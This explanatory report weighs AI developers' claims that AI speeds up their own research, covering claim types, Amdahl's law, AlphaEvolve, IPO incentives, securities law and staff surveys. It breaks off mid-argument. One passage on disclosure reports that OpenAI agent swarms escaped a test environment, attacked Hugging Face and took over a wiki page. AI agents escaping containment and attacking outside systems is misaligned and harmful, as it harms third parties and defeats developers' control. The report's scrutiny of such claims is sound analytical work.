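# How credible are AI developers' claims that AI is speeding up their own research?

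## What AI developers say, and what would make it checkable

Automated AI research and development is the use of AI systems to help build better AI systems. Several of the companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier models, say that they already do a lot of it, and since 2025 they have begun to publish figures. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that coding agents, which are models that write and run code on their own, worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that code found by an AI system cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent.

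Anthropic's number measures who wrote the code, OpenAI's measures how long machines were running, and Google's measures how long one very compute-intensive calculation takes, though it is easy to hear all three as the same claim that AI is speeding up AI.

The differences matter because, if AI speeds up AI research enough, each generation of models could bring on the next one sooner. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Outsiders have little evidence of how close it is. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information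 from companies."

### How a frontier model gets built

Developers create a frontier model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers using an enormous amount of data. Most of the research happens before and around that run. According to OpenAI, researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add the successful ideas to the core run. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

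Toner and colleagues divide the tasks between two jobs, research engineer and research scientist. Engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, collect data and look for efficiency gains. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas should get the company's computing power, or compute. Engineering used to take more of the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, interviewed eight researchers in 2024 and found that implementing a hypothesis took longer than coming up with one, though the work needed both.

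"AI does our research" could mean that a model writes an experiment's code, watches a run overnight and restarts it after a crash, or decides what to try next. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work into more than sixty tasks in six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch's own, and it describes them as quite subjective. OpenAI has since sorted its agents' output by these phases. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Anthropic likewise reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. By the companies' own accounts, then, the automation is mostly in engineering.

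### Five kinds of claim

Claims about AI-assisted research come in roughly five strengths, and they get harder to support as they go:

1. Use: how heavily staff rely on AI. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent usage, was getting through more than $600 of it a day at the prices customers pay.
2. Output: how much work AI produces or takes on. Lines of code merged and agent hours run are both output figures, so Anthropic's 80 percent and OpenAI's 3.1 belong here.
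3. The labour multiplier: how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than the same researcher would without it.
4. The progress multiplier: how many times faster a company's models improve than in a stated earlier period, or than they would in a world without AI assistance.
5. Attribution: the share of a measured acceleration that AI caused, as opposed to more compute, more staff or other changes.

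Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. Spending on agents pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so heavy use can coincide with modest output.

The amount of code produced is a poor guide to the labour multiplier. A model may write 300 lines for something an engineer would have done in 100. Somebody has to review those lines, and some of them do a job that was never worth a person's time. Anthropic acknowledges that the growth in its own code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed developers down in some cases. They also report that a successful machine-learning researcher at the workshop said AI could do in 30 minutes, on well-chosen tasks, what would have taken him hours. Because his estimate covers only the tasks that suit AI best, it doesn't measure the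 speedup over a whole working week.

### From faster tasks to faster models

Computer scientists have a rule for the next gap, Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the other parts allow. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

times faster. Take a project of ten working days, six of them coding, and let AI make the coding 10 times faster. The six days shrink to 0.6, the other four stay as they were, and the project now takes 4.6 days. In the formula that is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2 times faster. Infinitely fast coding would not help much more, since the four days remain and the ceiling is 1 / 0.4, or 2.5. Covering more of the work helps a great deal: if the same tenfold speed-up reached 90 percent of the project, the whole would go about 5.3 times faster.

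Speeding up one part of a project can also create more work for the slower parts. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once staff were pushing much more code. If the project above needed one extra day of review, it would take 5.6 days and the speed-up would drop to 1.8 times.

The law's assumption that the mix of work stays the same is questionable. When coding takes less time, people will do more of it, perhaps testing five ideas where they used to test one, and the extra experiments may well be useful. AI may also take on some of the work in the remaining four days. The workshop participants disagreed about this. Some expected automation to spread until the gains compounded, and others expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues add a further possibility, that researchers keep finding new kinds of necessary work that only people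 can do. Anthropic leans towards the fast view. It argues that most progress in AI is incremental (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, try again) and that Claude is good at this, so *p*, the share of the work open to automation, is large. That may be right, but counts of merged code can't settle it.

Labour is also only one input to research. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a 5x labour acceleration as one that is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run five times faster, and warns that this need not make the research itself five times faster. An experiment that a model codes in ten minutes may still need days on chips that other experiments are waiting for. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Ege Erdil, who co-founded a startup that aims to automate software engineering, argues that automating the research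 effort alone would not drive enormous gains in capability. Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research, who takes the prospect of runaway progress seriously, considers limited compute the strongest objection to it, but worries that AI could get around this limit by finding ways to get more out of the same chips.

Suppose a company shows that its models are improving twice as fast as they did two years ago. It will also have bought a lot of chips in that time. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly. If the extra compute alone would have made progress 1.6 times faster, everything else, including AI, accounts for a factor of only 1.25. A reader who sees only the "2x" learns very little about AI's contribution. A progress multiplier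 measured against a world without AI would isolate that contribution, but nobody can observe that world, so someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been in it.

### What makes a claim checkable

In this section, a claim is checkable if it has a defined measure, a baseline, data that someone outside the company can inspect, and a possible result that would count against it.

Many figures for AI-generated code are unclear about what they measure. Google said in 2024 that AI was generating over 25 percent of its new code, as Transformer reported. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50 percent for 2026 from Google's parent company, Alphabet. To interpret the rise, a reader would have to know whether an autocomplete suggestion counts the same as a file that an agent wrote alone, and whether the counting rule stayed the same. To interpret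 a claimed speedup, a reader also needs to know the baseline. A comparison with the same staff working without AI this month is very different from a comparison with the company two years ago, when it had fewer people and chips.

Data can be inspected without being made public. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share commercially sensitive metrics with only a few parties, such as outside auditors or government decision-makers.

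It is hard to think of a usage graph that would have counted against OpenAI's statement that its findings fit the impression, common among its staff, that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress," unless the graph showed researchers abandoning the tools. OpenAI does usefully warn that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its usage metrics, but it doesn't say how large the acceleration is. Forecasts are even harder to check. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a plateau can each explain away evidence against them. A developer making a claim about what has already happened inside the company should be able to say what evidence would count against it.

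### AlphaEvolve, a small claim with a number

AlphaEvolve is a good test because Google DeepMind made only modest claims about it. In this system, Gemini models propose programs, automated evaluators run and score them, and a database keeps the programs that will shape the next round of proposals. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the multiplication into blocks, which made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

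Amdahl's law connects those two figures. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 percent less time, so a 1 percent saving in total training time implies that the kernel took up roughly 5 percent of that time before the change. That share is plausible, but an outsider can't check the figures much further.

The claim is unusually strong on attribution, because engineers can swap one piece of code for another, leave everything else unchanged and time the result. Extra staff or chips need not distort the comparison. But the claim is also narrow. A 100-day training run now ends a day early, which is not the same as models improving 1 percent faster, and AlphaEvolve can only work on problems whose solutions a program can score.

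The claim does fairly well on three of the four conditions but falls short on data. Training time is a clear measure, although the announcement doesn't specify which Gemini model or how many runs. The baseline is the earlier kernel. A timing test that found no difference would refute the claim, but only Google can run that test. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, found the efficiency gains impressive but wrote that he couldn't evaluate them in depth because "not enough information is given," and that he lacked the expertise anyway.

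By contrast, outsiders can check AlphaEvolve's mathematical results. In one of them, the system placed 593 spheres in 11-dimensional space so that all of them touch a central sphere of the same size and none overlap. Anyone with the coordinates can confirm this by computing about 175,000 distances, which takes a laptop moments. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes many such constructions in detail and names similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Outsiders can therefore test the method, though they still can't test the 1 percent figure.

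Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on over 50 mathematics problems but published the statements of only the 13 on which the system beat the best known answer. Davis asked for the other statements, and for the human time, number of attempts and computing power behind each result. The announcement's claim that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation "from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments" should come with the same details about time, attempts and computing power. It is a claim about labour, but it compares people's working time with a machine's running time and leaves out the hours people spent preparing the problem. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a follow-up a year later, makes more comparisons of this sort but gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

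### The main claims since 2025

Most public claims by American developers are about use and output, or are forecasts and targets. Only Google's 1 percent figure, among the entries below, links a measured gain in training a model to a specific contribution from AI.

| Date | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that AI could be writing all code within a year (Transformer) | Forecast of output |
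| May 2025 | Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent | Training efficiency, with attribution |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says that GPT-5 "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" (Transformer) | Forecast, no measure |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI sets itself the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 | Target |
| Early 2026 | Alphabet puts the AI-generated share of new Google code at 50 percent (Chan and colleagues) | Output |
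| March 2026 | Anthropic polls 130 research staff, whose median estimate is about 4x their output without AI | Labour multiplier, self-estimated |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve did in two days cache-design work that had taken people months | Labour saving on one task |
| June 2026 | Anthropic says Claude writes over 80 percent of its merged code | Output |
| September 2026 | OpenAI declares the research-intern goal met, by its own measurements | Target, self-graded |
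| September 2026 | Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads | Use |

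## What companies gain and risk by making such claims

Anthropic and OpenAI made most of the 2026 claims in the table above, in a year when both were preparing to sell shares to the public. They also sell coding tools, compete for the same researchers and lobby over the same laws, and a reputation for fast, AI-driven research helps with all of this. These interests don't make the claims false, but they are a reason to consider what a company stood to gain from each statement and what it would have lost if the statement were wrong.

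### Selling shares

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before a public share offering. Three days later it published the post *When AI builds itself*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers wondered whether the post was partly meant to stir up hype before the listing.

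Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by early May, Anthropic had committed to publishing detailed information about how AI tools had sped up its work. That was before it announced the filing, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. But a listing takes months to prepare, and the people who made the promise may have known that one was coming.

The size of the financial incentive is easier to establish than anyone's motive. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the company at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share, including shares that staff and others have a right to receive. If talk of faster research raised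 that value by 1 percent, it added about $15 billion.

Investors had reason to care about the research claims in particular. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator thezvi interprets the October prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", at the core of the business plan. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

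Limits on when insiders can sell their shares somewhat weaken the motive for short-lived hype. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's co-founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to 365 days, so a claim that was discredited within months would hurt them. But other employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, and the company got its money at once. Staff who estimate their own speed-up in a company survey may also own shares whose price depends on the answer.

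OpenAI has not gone public as of December 2026. Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that OpenAI filed confidentially in June and that observers expect a listing by early 2027. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in the autumn that it would be ready in 2027. OpenAI was then trying to close a private funding round of about $30 billion, at a valuation that could exceed $1.4 trillion, before Anthropic went public, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

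Investors in these companies indirectly have the same incentive. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was in talks to join that round, and reports in June that OpenAI might delay its listing hurt SoftBank, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. Several of Anthropic's backers, including Nvidia and AMD, also make the chips that AI companies buy. An investor who repeats a developer's claim in stronger words is not an independent source, because the investor profits from the same belief and usually has less access to the data.

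### Customers, recruits and lawmakers

Claims about AI-written code also advertise the product that wrote it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) explains that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from Claude models and the applications built on them, including Claude Code. TechCentral.ie describes Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, as a key driver of the company's growth among business customers. OpenAI's figure of more than $600 a day in agent use by its median researcher therefore also describes the heavy use it would want from a paying customer.

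Companies have some reason not to exaggerate these claims, because customers can try the tools. A firm that buys Claude Code and gets unusable software will stop paying. But no customer can tell from using a coding tool whether it helped Anthropic finish its next model sooner, so the market discourages exaggeration about coding much more than exaggeration about research.

Companies may also make these claims to attract researchers, though that motive is easier to infer than to document. Researchers want the best tools and a job at the company that will lead the field, and a developer that appears to be pulling ahead can offer both. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue for each of them. With that much revenue per employee, even a small advantage in hiring is valuable.

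Critics accuse AI companies of talking up dramatic progress so that governments will pass rules that incumbents can afford to follow but newcomers can't, which they call building a moat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", Nolan reports, and the company rejects the description. Scientific American says sceptics see the June post as a business strategy to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic races towards it. It quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement.

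Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gives a different reason for publishing. He told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that the best approach was to give people "a sense of what's coming", and that he wanted lawmakers to understand the subject before it became a public argument. The moat theory also doesn't fit existing laws well. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, places its heaviest duties on frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small start-up escapes most of them. The theory better fits proposals to make the companies' own safety policies compulsory, because the incumbents have already paid for the staff and procedures required. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made such a proposal in September, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. He may be right that the rules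 are needed, even if they would also help OpenAI.

### Reasons to say less

A company that found a way to make its research much faster would have good reasons to keep it secret. If it disclosed that agents were better than its staff at choosing training data, for example, rivals would know where to spend their compute. Even an accurate general figure for the speedup could prompt a competitor to invest more. Companies therefore probably most want to withhold the details that outsiders would need to check their claims.

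Fear of alarming the public also gives companies a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI published its September figures weeks after a swarm of its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Kahn reports that evidence had also just emerged that a different swarm had taken over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had failed to disclose. Thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down the danger of its work in its prospectus and tries to sound as normal as possible. A company selling shares benefits from sounding both capable and safe, and claiming that AI is rapidly building better AI makes it sound more capable but less safe.

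The companies' own safety policies also give them a reason for restraint. These policies set research-acceleration thresholds, which are levels of AI-driven speed-up that require stronger safeguards or reports. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls its current threshold "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (translated back from the Spanish in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic*, 2026).

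The 2025 editions of the policy quantified dramatic acceleration using effective training compute, which combines the computing power spent on a model with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The threshold was two years of growth at that rate in a single year, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. In this report's terms, that is a progress multiplier of 2 relative to the 2018–2024 pace. The current threshold is harder to assess because it requires determining how much of the acceleration is "attributable to AI".

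Under the policy's 2025 editions, crossing the threshold required Anthropic to have much stronger security against theft of the model and to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic backed these requirements with a promise not to train a system without guaranteeing adequate safety measures in advance, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Nolan describes the replacement as a commitment to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts, which leaves the company much less constrained. Crossing the threshold today would therefore mainly oblige Anthropic to report its risks and how it is handling them, and would not automatically stop its training.

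OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the self-improvement category in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has two levels:

- **High:** a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet its "High" standard of security.
- **Critical:** a model can do AI research fully automatically. One sign would be a superhuman research agent. The other would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate to that level.

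OpenAI's High level is roughly a multiplier on researchers' labour, while the second sign of its Critical level is AI progress at five times the usual rate. Both use 2024 as the baseline. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress from an earlier baseline, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

The thresholds in a company's own policy affect which claims are convenient for it to make. Announcing that AI has doubled the pace of progress could have consequences under that policy, whereas announcing that AI writes 90 percent of the company's code would not, because output figures carry no obligations. The most comfortable claim is that the company is close to the threshold but has not reached it.

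According to Infobae, Anthropic wrote in the amended registration statement it filed on 2 November that it could reach its threshold imminently, based on internal estimates and on expectations about future models rather than current ones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), adds that Anthropic had concluded that no existing model had crossed it, though the company was still evaluating the underlying data. The claim to be close to the threshold but not past it may be accurate, but a company would also choose it to impress investors without taking on new duties. It therefore needs outside evidence of the kind that the research organisation METR sought during its eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

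### When to believe an interested speaker

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs the speaker nothing extra to make it falsely. Cheap talk can still carry information, especially if speaker and listener want some of the same things, but a listener should move less on it than on a statement that a liar would find expensive. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if true / chance of the statement if false)

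A company can be sincere in saying that AI has substantially sped up its research and still give outsiders almost no reason to change their minds, if it would probably have said so anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives even odds that the speedup is real. If the company would publish an enthusiastic post 95 percent of the time when it was real and 80 percent of the time when it was not, the post raises the probability from 50 percent to about 54 percent. A statement that the company would make 60 percent of the time if true but only 10 percent of the time if false, because a false version would harm the company, raises it to about 86 percent.

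US courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. Developers' caveats are a little like those statements because they weaken the companies' own claims. Anthropic concedes that its growth in code per engineer overstates the productivity gain. According to Kahn, OpenAI acknowledged that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

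These caveats deserve more trust than the headlines they qualify, mostly because the companies had no obvious need to volunteer them. Still, companies risk little by including them. Few readers remember a caveat, and a well-placed one makes the rest of a post more persuasive and gives the company's lawyers something to cite later.

In its November filing, according to 凤凰网's translation, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past failed to notice promptly when its research sped up substantially. The admission of late detection is more credible than the claim of a speedup, because no company selling shares wants to tell investors that it lost track of a serious risk, while faster research is good for the share price.

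Calls for a slowdown commit a company to less than they seem to. Anthropic's June proposal for a pause applied only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Nolan thought that unlikely, and Anthropic risked little by making an offer that bound nobody until everyone accepted. Saini and Wang point out that after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the release of new capabilities, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI. Amodei went further on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him promising that the company would pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and would not bend to business pressure. That promise doesn't depend on rivals, but it has no test for when a pause is due, so it would be hard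 to show that the company had broken it.

OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing is weak evidence about safety and even weaker evidence about research speed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave AI safety as a reason in September. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes him calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". But the delay already had other explanations. In June, Dina had reported that Altman was weighing a delay to hold out for a $1 trillion valuation. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's finance chief told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. Postponing the listing delays access to a huge pool of money, but OpenAI could afford to wait because it had a private round of $30 billion in prospect.

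Pausing training is a much bigger sacrifice. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after the attack on Hugging Face, and delaying a frontier model helps competitors. An outsider can reasonably conclude that the company thought something was badly wrong, but not that agents are speeding up its research. A model can be dangerous because it is good at breaking into computers, yet do very little to speed up model development. A sacrifice is evidence only for the belief that would have motivated it, and OpenAI's pause was about containment.

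A company's statements about research speed are strong evidence only if it could not easily make them when they were false. Letting an outsider inspect the data comes closest to meeting that standard. Thezvi notes that Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work within the company, without waiting for the rest of the industry. How much Anthropic risks by doing so depends on what the reviewers may see and publish.

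### What a false claim costs under securities law

False statements can also lead to expensive legal liability. In the United States the broadest provision is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It covers shares in private companies too, so a blog post that misled investors in a funding round could fall under it. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors who sue must also show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money because of it.

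The puffery defence would defeat lawsuits over many claims about AI research, because courts hold that no reasonable investor relies on vague corporate optimism. OpenAI's remark that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" would probably count as puffery, since it gives no amount. Anthropic's November filing is more exposed. According to Infobae, it states that Claude wrote over 90 percent of code contributions in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Both statements give a number and a period, and the second also gives a baseline. Such details make a claim easier to check but also easier to sue over, so companies have a reason to stay vague, and outsiders have a reason to take precise figures more seriously.

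Saying nothing carries even less legal risk. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A company that publishes figures on its code output therefore need not disclose a study showing a small labour multiplier, unless omitting it makes those figures misleading.

False claims in a registration statement carry stricter liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue over a material falsehood without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. They can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed and the banks that underwrote the sale. Everyone except the company can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Damages cannot exceed the offer price, and defendants can reduce them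 by showing that the shares fell for some other reason. A statutory safe harbour usually protects companies' forecasts if they include proper warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from it.

Companies are less exposed to liability for opinions than for statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court decided that a sincerely held opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it didn't believe the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for it that a reasonable investor would need. Anthropic's statement that it could reach its threshold imminently is an opinion of this sort. If no acceleration occurs, buyers who sue would have to show that the internal estimates did not exist or did not support the statement.

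Section 11 gives outsiders a reason to trust a figure more in a filing than in a blog post. Anthropic's November figure of over 90 percent is therefore better backed than its June figure of over 80 percent, at least as a report of what Anthropic counted, though it still measures only output. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect. Anthropic reportedly revised its passage on AI-assisted research on 10 November, so the 2 November wording counts only where it remained in the version that took effect.

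No regulator has vouched for these claims. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff review a filing and can demand changes, but they don't audit a company's code repository.

The SEC has punished some false claims about AI, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. Two later cases more closely resemble AI developers' claims about their own research, because they concerned how much of the work AI was doing. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors about a system for taking drive-through orders, most of which still needed human help,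 but it imposed no fine. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with raising more than $42 million on false claims of AI automation. According to prosecutors, he cited automation rates above 90 percent when the true rate was effectively zero and contractors were completing purchases by hand.

A statement about how much of a company's work is done by AI can therefore be a factual claim with legal consequences. But those companies were accused of describing technology that barely worked or that they didn't use, and Anthropic and OpenAI plainly use agents on a large scale. If they are misleading anyone, they are more likely doing it with accurate numbers that lead people to the wrong conclusion, which is much harder to prove.

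### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

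SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Claims about merged code have no obvious connection to such incidents, so exaggerating them would probably not break the law. Falsely stating that no model had crossed a research-acceleration threshold might well break it, if the threshold were part of the company's framework. The law is therefore better suited to catching developers that understate their progress than those that overstate it, while investors' lawsuits more often catch overstatement.

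The penalties are small. Only California's attorney general can bring a case under these provisions, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, about 0.001 percent of what Anthropic raised in November. The law also protects certain employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation. That protection may matter more than the fine, because most of the evidence that would disprove a claim about internal research is inside the company.

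## Anthropic's staff surveys of their own speed-up

Anthropic has asked its employees several times how much more they get done with AI than without it. Their typical answer was about 2x in February 2026 and about 4x in March, and by October users of the company's newest internal model were reporting about 12x. Taken literally, 12x means a researcher can finish what used to be a 40-hour week, including meetings, in 3 hours and 20 minutes. That is hard to believe, but the surveys are the most direct public evidence on the labour multiplier, so it is worth working out how far to discount them.

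### From 2x to 12x

The series starts in 2025 with the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. According to METR, the surveys in that card and in the one for Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. At least one of Anthropic's system cards drew on the company's power users, whose median answer was 2x and whose mean was over 3x, as wunan noted on the forum LessWrong. A mean that far above the median implies that a few people gave very high answers. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the median was 2x and the mean 2.5x, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

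In March, Anthropic polled 130 research staff on Slack about Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. Their median estimate of the speed-up was about 4x. Todd gives the system card's figure as a geometric mean, also of 4x. One answer of 100x would distort a geometric mean much less than it would an ordinary mean.

The October figure comes from informal Slack polls that METR saw during its eleven weeks inside the company and discussed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). News accounts differ slightly. The Indian Express reports an average of about 12x among staff using the most capable internal model, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says staff were working up to 12 times faster, which would make the figure a maximum.

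| Date | Model | Who answered | Reported multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Fewer than 20 staff | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff, on Slack | About 4x |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic staff, number not given | About 6x (half the October figure) |
| October 2026 | Newest internal model | Staff using that model, on Slack | About 12x |

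Todd calculated that the early figures were growing about 16-fold a year, though he doubted their absolute size. The growth rate is doubtful too, because the sample changed along with the model. Staff also probably exaggerate more as the tools improve, since people shift their time towards whatever AI does fastest, and this would inflate the growth rate as well as the level.

Infobae reports that METR called the October answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because individual gains are not the same as company-wide acceleration. In passages quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR describes the surveys and interviews as "challenging to interpret" but consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. An employee could honestly answer 12x even if the overall pace only doubled, because the answer describes individual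 gains.

### What "4x" could mean

The March figure is supposed to cover output on work that staff would have done anyway. That condition matters, because people with a fast tool take on different work. METR gives the example of academics who use AI to make small websites. Suppose a site would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and an academic spends a tenth of the week on it. The week then contains

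0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

weeks' worth of work at the old speed. The academic can honestly report a 3.9x speed-up even if everything else takes exactly as long as before and nobody much needed the website.

Asking only about work that people would have done anyway excludes the website, but respondents may not follow that instruction. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, with AI, and estimate how long those would have taken without it. Their estimates would then include work like the website.

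Even a respondent who follows the instruction may not be reporting serial labour acceleration, which is how much faster everyone at the company would have to work, without any AI, to give the same benefit. This measure covers the whole job, so a researcher who thinks mainly of coding would overstate it. In the ten-day project that illustrated Amdahl's law, that researcher would report 10x because coding became ten times faster, but the whole project became only 2.2 times faster. A true 4x would require fitting a 40-hour week, including meetings, reading and arguments about what to try next, into 10 hours.

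Restricting the question to work that people would have done anyway can also make the answer too low, because it excludes experiments that were too laborious to attempt before AI. Such an experiment may be the most valuable thing a researcher does all month, and serial labour acceleration would count it.

A manager might instead ask how many times larger the company would have to be, without AI, to do as well. That multiple is the parallel labour acceleration, and it is worth much less than an equal multiple of thinking speed. Four researchers usually can't finish in one week a project that takes one researcher four weeks, because some steps have to wait for others and the four have to keep each other informed. Supervising several agents at once is closer to having more colleagues than to thinking faster.

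### Greenblatt's case against 4x

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research argued in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was very unlikely to be giving Anthropic a 4x serial labour acceleration. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimated the acceleration at about 1.55x, or about 1.75x for research engineering alone.

His argument works mostly from what would follow if 4x were true. He assumes that research speed depends on labour and on the computing power available for experiments, with labour slightly more important. Speeding up labour by a factor *L*, while experiment compute stays the same, then speeds up research by *L*^0.55. Better research accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress in his model, and the other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do nothing for. So:

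progress multiplier = 2/3 × *L*^0.55 + 1/3

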